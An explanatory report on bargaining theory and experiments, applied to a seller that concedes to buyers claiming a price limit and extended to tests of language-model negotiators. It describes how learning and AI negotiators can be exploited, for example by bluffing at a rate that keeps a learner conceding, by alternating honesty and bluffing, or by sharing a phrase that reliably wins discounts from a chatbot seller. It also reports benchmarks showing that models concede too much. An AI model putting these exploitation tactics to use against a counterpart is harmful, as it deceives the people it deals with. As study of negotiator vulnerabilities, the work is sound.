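*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares obstinate bargainers, who insist on their demands, with sophisticated ones, who adapt to the demand they expect. A sophisticated bargainer always gets a deal if one is available, but also rewards the greediest opponents.

Suppose that pairs of bargainers divide a pie of size 1. Following Dawid and Dermietzel's account of the model, an adaptive bargainer who meets someone demanding 0.8 takes the remaining 0.2, and two adaptive bargainers take half each. Two people who both demand 0.8 get nothing. If a share *x* of the population demands 0.8 and everyone else adapts, the average payoffs are

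0.8(1 − *x*) for demanding 0.8, and

0.2*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) for adapting.

These are equal when *x* is 60%. Collisions between greedy bargainers stop them from spreading further, but 36% of all meetings end without a deal, and everyone averages only 0.32. Even greedier bargainers can invade, because someone who demands 0.9 gets it from the 40% who adapt, for an average of 0.36.

The same thing can happen to a seller that concedes. In our example, the only limit buyers claim is 60, so the seller never goes below 60. If it matched any claimed limit above its cost, a buyer who said "41 is my limit" would do better than one who said "60", and the seller's profit would shrink to 1.

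Ellingsen finds that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an equal split. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, these bargainers must make up more than half of the population for the split to be stable, with adaptive bargainers making up the rest. Someone who demands the whole pie gets it from every adaptive bargainer and nothing from the obstinate ones, so if fewer than half are adaptive, that person gets less on average than the half pie everyone else gets.

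However, nothing in the model keeps the share of adaptive bargainers below half. In a population that always splits equally, adaptive and fair obstinate bargainers earn the same, so their shares can drift. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 bargainers over 50,000 periods, with bargainers imitating successful ones and occasionally changing strategy at random. When all were obstinate, the population quickly settled on equal splits. Adding an adaptive strategy led to repeated spells of disagreement and unequal demands. The length of these spells depended on factors such as how often bargainers reconsidered their strategies and how many others they could observe.

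Ellingsen also finds that sophisticated behaviour survives in environments that are noisy enough, where a fixed demand can exceed what the other side can give. Our seller faces the same problem, since a fixed price of 100 loses every constrained buyer. It therefore has a reason to adapt, which greedy buyers can exploit.

The main weakness of this model for our purposes is its assumption that bargainers can recognise each other's strategies. Dawid and Dermietzel point out that Ellingsen refers to truthful communication without describing how it would work. An adaptive bargainer in the model concedes to people who really will not move, but a seller on the phone has only the other person's word that they won't.

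### How a few obstinate bargainers give cover to the rest

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, drop the assumption that obstinacy is visible. Each party knows what a deal is worth to both of them, but not whether the other is an obstinate type. A small share of people are obstinate types, and everyone else can imitate them and give in later. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, explains that neither party wants to reveal that it is flexible, because this amounts to "admitting defeat". Once one party does, the other can keep insisting and expect to win.

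The contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose our seller faces a buyer who values the good at 100. The buyer insists on 60 and the seller on 90. Waiting costs each of them 3% of the value of a deal per day.

If the seller gives in now, it earns 60 − 40 = 20. Waiting a day costs it 3% of that, or 0.6. If the buyer gives in instead, the seller earns 50, which is 30 more. The seller is indifferent between waiting and giving in if the buyer has a 2% chance of giving in each day, since 2% of 30 is 0.6. A buyer who gives in gains 10, so a day's wait costs them 0.3, and they are indifferent if the seller has a 1% chance of giving in each day.

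These are the rates in equilibrium. If the buyer gave in more often than 2% of the time, the seller would strictly prefer to wait, and if they gave in less often, the seller would give up at once. In general, if the two sides demand shares *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> of the gain from trade and have discount rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, side 1 concedes at the rate

*λ*<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>) / (*α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> − 1),

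and the same formula with the labels swapped gives *λ*<sub>2</sub>. A side that asks for more concedes more slowly, because it leaves the other side with less to lose by waiting.

Only flexible bargainers ever concede, so the longer someone holds out, the more likely they are to be obstinate. If a share *z* of those making a demand are obstinate and nobody gives in at the start, their reputation is complete after

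*T* = −ln(*z*) / *λ*.

A bargainer's reputation for obstinacy is complete once every flexible bargainer has given in, because anyone still insisting is then certainly obstinate. If 5% of buyers and 5% of sellers are obstinate, the buyer's reputation would be complete after 150 days and the seller's after 300.

That can't be an equilibrium, because both reputations must be complete at the same time. If the buyer's were complete first, any flexible seller would give in that day, since waiting would be pointless. Flexible buyers would see this coming and stop conceding shortly before, which would upset the rates that keep both sides indifferent. The slower side must therefore give in at the beginning with some probability, which removes enough flexible sellers for the reputation of those who remain to catch up. That probability is 1 − *z*e<sup>*λT*</sup>, where *z* and *λ* belong to the slower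 side and *T* is the faster side's time. Here it is 1 − 0.05 × e<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 78%.

| Seller insists on | Obstinate buyers | Obstinate sellers | Buyer's time | Seller's time | Who yields at once, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5% | 5% | 150 days | 300 days | Seller, 78% |
| 90 | 30% | 5% | 60 days | 300 days | Seller, 91% |
| 90 | 5% | 30% | 150 days | 120 days | Buyer, 44% |
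| 80 | 5% | 5% | 100 days | 100 days | Neither |
| 75 | 5% | 5% | 75 days | 60 days | Buyer, 45% |

In the second row, buyers who never budge are as common as the constrained buyers in our example. Since a seller can't tell constrained buyers from flexible ones who insist, every constrained buyer makes it easier for flexible ones to insist. If a seller is known to be flexible, its *z* is zero, so its reputation can never be complete and it must yield at once. An AI seller could easily be in this position if customers know that its software always gives in eventually.

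The last two rows show that a seller can earn more by asking for less. At 90, a flexible seller expects to earn only 20, the same as if it had conceded immediately. At 75, it expects about 27, because the buyer often gives in at the start. A seller that insisted on 100 would do worst of all. Buyers would never give in, because they would gain nothing by it, and every flexible seller would yield at once. Insisting on 100 worked earlier only because that price was final, whereas here either side can keep waiting.

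Delay can waste much of a deal's value when neither side yields at once. In the fourth row, a flexible seller and a flexible buyer can each expect 20 from a deal worth 60 in total, so delay wastes the other 20. The chance that two obstinate people meet and never agree is only 0.25%, so nearly all the loss comes from flexible people imitating obstinate ones.

As in Cramton's model, delay also makes firmness informative. In the fourth row, the chance that a buyer who is still insisting is obstinate rises from 5% to 22% after 50 days, because many flexible buyers would have given up by then.

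Abreu and Gul prove that the outcome does not depend on who makes offers and when, provided both sides can make them often. They also let each side choose which obstinate demand to imitate. As the number of flexible people imitating a demand grows, obstinate people become a smaller share of those who make it, and the demand becomes weaker. As obstinate types become very rare on both sides, delay disappears in nearly all cases. The seller in the first row yields at once 78% of the time when 5% of each side is obstinate, 90% of the time when 1% is, and 99% of the time when 0.01% is. If there are obstinate types for every possible demand, each side's share of the gain depends only on patience. A buyer and seller who are equally patient would then settle near 70, halfway between 40 and 100.

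In one model of bargaining, even a tiny number of truly obstinate people can determine how everyone else bargains. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested this model in the laboratory and found that participants imitated obstinate types. But the model assumes that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other, and a seller facing a mixture of buyers doesn't know this.

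In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Pei and Vairo (2023) allow the seller's cost to be private. The buyer can then offer a price between the two possible costs. With the earlier costs of 40 and 70, only a low-cost seller can accept 60 without a loss, so a high-cost seller can credibly hold out, and it demands the entire gain. Even a truthful high-cost seller has to delay, because low-cost sellers would otherwise copy its demand. Pei and Vairo find that this wasteful delay persists even when obstinate types are extremely rare, provided that the two costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough.

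### Exploiting a negotiator that learns

A counterpart can gain from insisting, even without a reputation or a convincing story, if the other side learns from results. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, studied this with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent estimates how much each action earns, updates its estimates after every round, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings.

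They paired it with a strategy they called Bully. Bully works out a learner's best response to each action Bully could take, chooses the action that leaves Bully best off, and never changes it. They tested the pair in the game of chicken, where each player can swerve or drive straight. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5.

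Bully always goes straight. Against it, the learner earns 1.5 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so it learns to swerve. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged about 3.38. It fell short of 3.5 only because the learner acted at random one time in ten, and half of those random moves were to go straight. When two of the simplest learners played each other, they averaged about 2.45, with large differences between runs.

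A regular customer could do the same to our seller. Suppose a flexible buyer needs the good every week but buys only at 60. A seller that learns from sales earns 20 by charging 60 and nothing by charging 100, so it learns to charge 60. The buyer loses nothing by refusing to pay 100, since the good is worth exactly 100 to them. They don't need to say anything, because the seller learns from the refusals.

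Bully works only against someone who adapts. Two Bullies in a game of chicken would both drive straight on and get 1 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect, Bully always defects, and it earned only about 1.2 against learners. Another strategy, Godfather, which offered to cooperate and punished any refusal, earned about 2.95 against a learner that could remember its own last move. Littman and Stone also suggest that an agent may benefit from convincing a bully that it cannot understand threats. For example, a buyer has no reason to refuse a seller's price if refusing won't change it.

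Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study how much a counterpart can extract in the long run from no-regret learners. This broad class of learning algorithms does about as well on average, over many rounds, as it would have done by sticking to its best single action. They compare the counterpart's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond as best it can. They prove that the counterpart can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some mixture of the others.

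In our example, their result applies to a single, widely used AI agent that haggles for all the flexible buyers while the seller learns whether to concede or hold. If the agent bluffs for everyone, the seller learns to hold and the bluffs save nothing. If it bluffs for just under 3 in 14 of its users, conceding stays slightly more profitable than holding, so the seller keeps conceding. The agent then saves its users an average of 40 × 3/14, or about 8.6.

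The seller earns 42 per buyer, because its losses to bluffers cancel out its gains from selling to constrained buyers. A seller checking its accounts would see nothing wrong, because conceding never earns less than holding firm.

The agent could also alternate between honesty and bluffing. During 11 days of honest claims, conceding puts the seller ahead by 6 per buyer per day, or 66 in total. The agent could then bluff for every buyer for 3 days, which costs the seller 22 per buyer per day and cancels the gain of 66. A seller that goes by its cumulative results would concede the whole time. The average saving is still 8.6 because, as Deng and colleagues prove, a counterpart cannot beat its Stackelberg value when the learner has only two actions.

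In games with three or more actions, the counterpart can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg value. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based, meaning that they nearly always choose whichever action has done best so far. In one published example, the learner chooses between Left, Mid and Right. For the first half of the game, the counterpart makes Left slightly profitable, Mid costly and Right worth zero, so the learner chooses Left. In the second half, the counterpart changes its play so that Left becomes costly and Mid profitable. The learner soon abandons Left, but Mid's total stays below zero almost until the end because of its earlier losses. The learner therefore chooses Right, which is what the counterpart wants. The counterpart earns an average of about 1 per round, although its Stackelberg value is zero.

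A seller that learns among several discount levels could be manipulated in a similar way. Bully needs hardly any computation, though finding the best possible strategy against a learner may be impractical, as the title of *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) suggests. One defence is an algorithm with no swap regret, which compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which it chose that action. In the game above, this comparison would show that Mid would have done better whenever the algorithm chose Right. Deng and colleagues prove that such an algorithm holds the counterpart to its Stackelberg value. Even against such a seller, the buying agent in our example would save its users 8.6 each, so a seller that wants to keep that money has to do more than learn well from its own sales.

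## Experiments with people: reacting to firmness and faking it

Models of learning in bargaining assume that some sellers give in to firmness that buyers lose nothing by showing, until those sellers learn from experience not to. They also assume that buyers bluff more once they see bluffing work. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions on people, mostly students bargaining for small sums.

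### Tough offers and tough words

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 34 studies of hard and soft bargaining. Hard bargainers got more money, while soft bargainers had better relations. More than 7,000 people participated in the experiments, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press account of the analysis.

Hard bargaining in this literature usually means demanding a lot and conceding little. A buyer who opens at 45 and slowly rises to 60 counts as a hard bargainer even if they never mention a limit. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of insistence from the anchoring effect of the opening offer.

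*Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* comes closer to testing words alone, because its experiments varied the tone but kept the first offer constant. "Tough and firm" messages differed from "warm and friendly" ones mainly in length and politeness. According to a summary by HKUST (2022), the researchers ran a field test in which they posed as a buyer looking for an iPhone on Craigslist, and firm messages got larger discounts. In the laboratory, pairs bargained over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid about 15% more.

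That is a sizeable discount for leaving out pleasantries. If all flexible buyers wrote curtly and our seller cut its price from 100 to 87 for them, it would earn 0.7 × 47, or about 33 per buyer, instead of 42. It wouldn't gain any constrained buyers, since 87 is still too much for them.

Firmness may work less well at a distance. According to the trade-press account, hard bargaining works best when the two sides can see each other, and less well by phone or internet. The Craigslist sellers still made concessions in response to written messages.

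### Inferring a limit from anger

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) examines why people concede, and *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) describes its three experiments in detail. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and service contract. They received course credit or about $4. Only those who reached a deal could enter a $40 lottery, and the points they earned became their tickets.

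The buyer was a computer program that made the same six offers to everyone, though the students thought it was another student. After the first, third and fifth rounds, they read a note about what the buyer meant to offer next. One group also read that the buyer was angry, another read that the buyer was happy, and a third read nothing about the buyer's feelings.

Over the six rounds, students lowered their demands by 210 points against the angry buyer, 173 against the neutral one and 122 against the happy one. Compared with the neutral buyer, looking happy reduced the students' concessions slightly more than looking angry increased them. The experimenters stopped the bargaining after the sixth round, so the results show how far students moved but not how many deals the buyer's anger would have prevented.

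The second experiment, with 103 students, also varied how much the buyer conceded. Afterwards the students estimated the worst terms the buyer would have accepted, on a scale from 1 to 15 where a higher number means a tougher limit.

| Buyer's concessions | Points conceded to angry buyer | Points conceded to happy buyer | Estimated limit, angry buyer | Estimated limit, happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
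| Small | 240 | 73 | 8.98 | 7.17 |
| Moderate | 219 | 146 | 8.38 | 8.06 |
| Large | 208 | 166 | 7.50 | 7.38 |

The first row is closest to insistence because the buyer hardly moves. Students conceded more than three times as much to an angry buyer of this kind as to a cheerful one who made identical offers. The two estimated limits correspond to about $135 and $144 on the experiment's price scale. The students treated anger as evidence of the buyer's reservation price, just as our conceding seller treats "60 is my limit".

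These estimates statistically accounted for about two fifths of anger's effect in that row. But the students gave them after the bargaining, so some may have been justifying concessions they had already made.

A bigger problem with applying the result to bluffing is that the experimenters had told the students that the buyer did not know anyone could read the notes. Such a buyer has no reason to pretend, but one who tells the seller "60 is my limit" does.

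The third experiment, with 77 students, separated the two cases. The students still read the buyer's private notes and also received messages that the buyer had knowingly sent. When the messages were friendly, students demanded an average of 465 points from a buyer who was privately angry and 541 from one who was privately happy. When the messages were angry, the private notes made little difference, with average demands of 532 and 522.

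The students could see that a buyer who was privately happy but sent angry messages was bluffing. They demanded only 19 points less from that buyer than from an openly happy one. A privately angry buyer did worse by sending angry messages than by sending friendly ones. Van Kleef's explanation is that angry messages frightened the students, who then paid less attention to the notes. These results are uncertain because each group had only about 17 students, and real sellers don't get to read a buyer's private notes. Still, angry messages helped the buyer much less than anger the students thought they had overheard.

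Other experiments on emotion have had different results. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) note that some researchers found people cooperated more with a happy opponent than with an angry one.

### Threats and the anger behind them

Many experiments on threats use the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a threat to reject a low one should have no effect.

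Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, found that lies about private information and empty threats changed both offers and responses, in the short and the long term. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, add that responders in that experiment who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones, so the proposers had reason to take the threats seriously.

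Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that the link is anger. In one version of their game, the first player can share $20 by keeping $9 and leaving $11, or grab $19 and leave $1. After a grab, the second player can accept the $1 or punish the first player by destroying all $20. Punishing costs the second player only $1, but a purely self-interested player would never do it.

In their model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best they can still get. The second player's utility after a grab is

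own payoff − *θ* × frustration × the other player's payoff,

where *θ* measures how prone they are to anger. Someone who expected $11 and can now get at most $1 has a frustration of 10. Accepting gives them 1 − *θ* × 10 × 19 and punishing gives them 0, so they punish if *θ* is above 1/190. Someone who expected the grab isn't frustrated and takes the dollar.

Making a threat can then make it credible. A second player who announces that they will punish a grab comes to expect a fair share, and that higher expectation makes them angrier if they don't get it. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this on 294 people, who played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned about $24 on average. Half the sessions allowed free-form messages. In a preliminary draft, they report that threats deterred grabbing and led to more punishment.

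When speakers feel bound by a claim in this way, making it carries some risk of losing the deal. If enough people who claim a limit of 60 would walk away when refused, a seller has good reason to concede even to those who could pay 100. If *w* is the share of refused bluffers who walk away, the threshold at which conceding stops being profitable is 6/(28 − 42*w*), instead of 6/28.

| Refused bluffers who walk away | Bluffing share at which conceding stops paying |
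|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| 1 in 5 | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 86% |

Dufwenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) in which participants made nine threats. Participants had the chance to carry out five of these and carried out only one. Five cases are too few to base a pricing policy on. But if people typically carried out one threat in five, the seller could tolerate somewhat more bluffing than in the original example, though not nearly enough to concede to everyone.

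The argument is also about angry people, and it doesn't automatically apply to AI agents negotiating for them. A buyer's agent can send the same furious message its owner would and accept 100 a minute later, unless someone has instructed it to walk away.

### What happens to liars who are found out

In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), anonymous pairs played four ultimatum games and exchanged messages. Participants had private information about the money at stake or about what they would get if the talks failed. For example, a proposer with $30 to divide could claim to have $10 and offer $5 as an even split.

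Both sides deceived more when the other side would never learn the truth, and proposers deceived most when they had the most to gain. Responders punished proposers whose lies the experimenters revealed, rejecting their offers more often than similar offers from proposers who had told the truth or had not been caught lying.

In our market of buyers and sellers, a penalty for false claims limited bluffing. But Boles and colleagues found that exposing liars had little effect on what they did next. Four games may be too few to learn from, or the liars may have thought lying was worth an occasional rejection. Either way, a seller can't assume that catching bluffers will soon make them honest.

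### Why faked anger can backfire

Pretending to be angry in person is harder than typing a claim about a limit, and people often notice the pretence. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) compared surface acting, in which a person puts on an angry expression without feeling angry, with deep acting, in which the person works up the actual feeling.

In their first experiment, conducted face to face, negotiators who surface-acted anger drew higher demands from their opponents than those who showed no emotion, and were trusted less. In the second, participants watched a video of a potential buyer offering $2,400 for a car priced at $3,500, according to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It’s Real*. The offer was the same in every video. Participants asked for more when the buyer surface-acted anger than when he was neutral,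 and for less when he deep-acted it, because he seemed tougher.

The "genuine" anger was also acted, so this result doesn't show that people reward sincere anger and punish insincere anger. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* explains that the actor produced it by thinking about something else that had once made him angry. The feeling was real, but it had nothing to do with the car or with what he could pay for it. Participants detected the bad acting, but the good acting made them overestimate how tough the buyer was.

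Hideg and Van Kleef (2017) found that faked anger lowered trust and raised demands only among people who score low on dialectical thinking, a readiness to accept inconsistencies. An AI negotiator that reads typed messages can't judge a face or voice, so a claim written without feeling can look exactly like a sincere one.

Campagna, Mislin and colleagues (2016) argue in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* that faking anger looks effective in the usual experiments, where a computer program or hired actor displays it, but that these experiments leave out what happens afterwards. In their four studies, they had real negotiators misrepresent their anger, in some cases for a bonus. The pretence brought little immediate benefit. It angered the other side, the pretenders then became angry too, and both sides trusted each other less, which made it harder to carry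 out the deal and to do business again.

How much this would deter our buyers depends on the product. A building contractor whose client bullied the price down can cut corners for months, but a phone company that grants a discount delivers the same signal as before.

Andrade and Ho's *Gaming emotions in social interactions* (2009) tested most directly whether listeners stop responding once they know that the speaker may be pretending. It reports three experiments on people who misrepresent their feelings for gain. Van Dijk and colleagues (2018) write that participants could tell a proposer how angry they were before the proposer made a final offer, and that they exaggerated their anger. According to ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off*, participants gained by exaggerating, but the gain disappeared when proposers learned that the reports might be inflated.

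That is roughly the informed response our seller should make, and it took only a warning, not losing money to hundreds of bluffers first. This doesn't show whether a warning in an AI negotiator's instructions would work equally well.

### Copying an obstinate player

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the theory of obstinate types by adding computer players that never changed their demands. Both sides first named the share they wanted. If the two demands were incompatible, each side repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. Participants copied the computer players' demands, as the theory predicts. They also made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have.

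*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants could opt out of bargaining. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after every round. Some players were robots that always demanded 70%, and everyone knew how common the robots were. In theory, two self-interested people who knew that no robots were present would agree at once on a split of about 53% to 47%.

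With robots present, a person who demands 70% may be mistaken for a robot, and the other side may settle for 30%. In some sessions, either player could end the talks, which gave each of them a third of the pie. Because a third is more than 30%, no one should give in to a demand for 70%, so imitating a robot becomes pointless. Heggedal and colleagues found that this option sharply reduced imitation and delay when robots were present.

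Our seller has a similar option if it is short of stock. If another customer would pay 65 for the same unit, the seller gains nothing by selling it for 60, and flexible buyers gain nothing by claiming that 60 is their limit. A hotel with one room left may be in this position, but a streaming service never is, because it can't run out of stock.

The option did not make bargaining more efficient, though. Some participants ended the talks over offers they considered unfair, even when accepting would have paid them more. In games without robots, the option did not change how often people made obstinate demands. Some participants were stubborn even with no robot to copy, and their aggressive demands remained common in later games.

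The imitation occurred mainly when the experimenters had told everyone that robots were present. Outside a laboratory, nobody announces how many buyers are constrained, and buyers and sellers may estimate the number quite differently. A bluffing buyer needs the seller to believe that constrained buyers are common, whether or not they are.

### Talk that works better than theory allows

The evidence so far concerns people who use talk to get a bigger share, but talk can also help people find deals they would otherwise miss. Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman tested this in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002). A buyer and a seller each privately knew what a good was worth to them and submitted a price. They traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

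If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, no equilibrium between self-interested people in such a game captures more than 84% of the possible gains from trade, with or without talk. Each side shades its price to get a better deal, so they miss trades in which both had only a little to gain. Valley and colleagues found that pairs who talked beforehand beat this theoretical limit. Many agreed on a single price while talking, then both submitted it.

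This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the theory, in which talk about private values carries no information. It also matters for our seller, who earns more by conceding when fewer than 21% of flexible buyers bluff. Some groups of people may well be that honest.

But efficient bargaining can still be bad for the seller. In our example, the total gain is 48 per buyer. If every flexible buyer bluffs and the seller always concedes, every buyer gets the good, so the bargaining is perfectly efficient, but the seller earns only 20 and the buyers keep 28. An experimenter testing whether conceding benefits the seller would have to measure how the two sides divide the gain as well as how much of it they lose.

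### When the counterpart is a machine

The people in these experiments mostly thought they were facing other people. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by contrast, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played simple games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, with either another person or an AI agent.

Participants cooperated less with the AI than with people and took advantage of it more often, even though they expected it to cooperate as much as a person would. The cause therefore wasn't distrust of machines, and people seemed to feel less obliged to return a machine's cooperation.

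A 2025 follow-up by Karpus and colleagues found that participants in the United States exploited artificial agents more than they exploited humans, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally.

None of these games involves haggling or a claim about a limit, so they don't measure how often people would lie to an AI seller. They do suggest that a company shouldn't assume customers will be as honest with an AI seller as they are with human staff. Suppose that 15% of flexible buyers would bluff to a person and 30% to a chatbot. Conceding earns the company 43.8 per buyer when a person does the selling and 39.6 when the chatbot does. Holding at 100 earns 42 in both cases, so conceding is the better policy only when a person does the selling.

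Heggedal and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which they told people after each game whether their opponent had been a human or a robot. They thought people might be embarrassed to be caught acting like a robot, but the disclosure made little difference to how many did so. Being caught by a machine is unlikely to deter people more than being caught by another person, and customers have already talked AI shopkeepers into discounts without much sign of embarrassment.

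### Short experiments and long adaptation

In some experiments, the effect of costless words fades even within a session. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had one player try to deter others from entering a market. Costless threats deterred entry in the early periods of play, and players who made threats then became more eager to fight. Dufwenberg and colleagues mention an experiment by Masclet and others (2013) in which threats increased contributions to a common fund, but the effect weakened with repetition.

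However, the aggressive demands in Heggedal and colleagues' experiment did not die out. People in a laboratory may stop responding to threats sooner than they stop making them. That would help sellers who can learn but hurt those who can't.

A session with students is a poor model of millions of customers dealing with one AI system. In the experiments with several games, participants often faced a new opponent in each game. They could learn that people in general give way, but not that a particular opponent gives way after the third refusal. Customers of a widely used AI negotiator face, in effect, the same opponent every time. They can test it at any hour, start again if an attempt fails, and post the phrase that worked online.

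Suppose 1% of our flexible buyers know such a phrase and each of them teaches it to one more buyer every month. The share who know it would then pass 21% in the fifth month. An experiment in which people sell phones to a computer for six rounds can't show this spread, however carefully it is designed.

The experiments also leave out the seller's ability to adapt. A company can read its negotiator's transcripts, notice that suspiciously many customers are using the same sentence, and change the policy overnight for every customer. Students can't change one another's behavior this way, and none of these experiments shows whether the company or its customers would adapt faster. A better test would let the same people return to one negotiator for months and share advice between visits, while leaving the seller free to change its policy.

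## Tests of language-model negotiators against firm counterparts

Researchers can test what makes a language model concede by running the same negotiation hundreds of times and changing one thing about its counterpart. The model may be responding to words (the buyer says that 60 is their limit), to firm offers (the buyer barely raises their bid, whatever they say) or to an anchor (the buyer opened very low). The tests below use models as released, with no extra training in bargaining.

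### How to tell words, offers and anchors apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model that plays our seller makes concessions. She writes and runs four versions of a program that plays the buyer and makes six offers, ignoring everything the seller does.

| Version | Buyer's six offers | Buyer's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 | Neutral |
| Words | 50, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 | "I really can't go much higher" |
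| Firm offers | 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 | Neutral |
| Anchor | 30, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 | Neutral |

If the seller comes down further in the second version than in the first, the messages must be the cause. The third version tests the effect of slow concessions, and the fourth tests the effect of the opening. Van Kleef and colleagues used the second method with students, who negotiated with a computer buyer that made the same offers whether it seemed angry or happy.

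Yielding to firm offers is easier to defend than yielding to verbal insistence. A low bid that hardly moves is some evidence that the buyer's limit is low, because a buyer who could pay more would risk losing the deal by bidding the same way.

Cosentino and colleagues cite NegotiationArena, an early test platform from 2024, as evidence that tactics such as aggression can change payoffs. Models on the platform that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by about 20%. Desperation is as hard to check as a spending limit, but a model told to act desperate may also change its offers, so the gain may not come from the pleading. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also long out of date.

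### Rigid rules and computed equilibria

A fixed rule makes a good test opponent because nothing the model does can change it. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied agents dividing a set of items that each side values differently. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a strategy, estimated how the strategies do against each other, and looked for equilibria in the choice between them. They found that a rigid rule could exploit some of the models.

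Suppose a fair division gives each side items it values at 6 points. A negotiator following a rigid rule demands items it values at 9 and leaves the other side items worth 2 to that side. A model that accepts gets 2 and one that refuses gets nothing, so accepting is the best response if they meet only once. The rigid negotiator gets 9 when an opponent yields and nothing otherwise. If fair proposals always succeed, it earns more on average than a fair proposer only when more than two thirds of opponents yield. As with the adaptive bargainers in Ellingsen's model, yielding may be the right choice in each game and still make it profitable for others to be rigid.

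A rule of this kind wins through its proposals, so its success is evidence that the models yield to firm offers. We can infer little from it about whether they would yield to a mere claim.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares models with a computed equilibrium in auctions, markets and public goods games, and also tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. It reports that models concede too much, are vulnerable to anchoring and "strategic pressure", and often reach inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

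An auction shows how to measure the loss from conceding too much. Suppose two people submit sealed bids for an item, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and each person's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. Someone who values the item at 80 bids 40, wins 80% of the time and gains 40 × 0.8 = 32 on average. If they bid 60 instead, they always win but gain only 20, which is 12 less.

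Nobody insists on anything in such an auction, so if models give away too much there as well, part of the problem may be a general tendency to settle for less, which a firm counterpart can exploit but doesn't cause. "Strategic pressure" could also mean tough bids, tough words or both.

Departing from equilibrium isn't always a mistake, though, since our seller gains by conceding when few buyers bluff. Results against adversarial opponents are therefore a better measure of exploitability than distance from equilibrium.

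### Counterparts with known limits

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a model bargains over a price with a program that follows a fixed but not completely rigid rule. The program has a hidden reservation price, a hidden level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The researchers know all three, so they can work out how well a model could have done.

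When the program makes a counter-offer, it closes part of the gap between its last offer and its limit:

next offer = last offer + *λ* × (limit − last offer) + a little random noise.

The fraction *λ* is higher for an urgent counterpart and lower for an aggressive one. It also depends on how much the model has been conceding.

This creates the same problem our seller faces. Ignoring the noise, suppose three buyers have just offered 50. One has a limit of 100 and a *λ* of 20%, so their next two offers are 60 and 68. Another has a limit of 60 and the same *λ*, and offers 52 and then 53.6. A third has a limit of 100 but is aggressive, with a *λ* of 4%, and offers 52 and then 53.9. After three offers, the aggressive flexible buyer looks almost the same as the constrained one, so firm offers give the seller some information but don't reliably show which kind of buyer is making them.

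Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of these, no price suited both sides. Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple rules that conceded 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The table shows some results from the negotiations where a deal was possible. The last column converts each share into a price for our seller, whose cost is 40, facing a buyer who would pay up to 100. These prices are only a rough guide because the shares average the results for buyers and sellers.

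| Negotiator | Deals reached | Share of the gain when it reached a deal | Equivalent price for our seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 77 |
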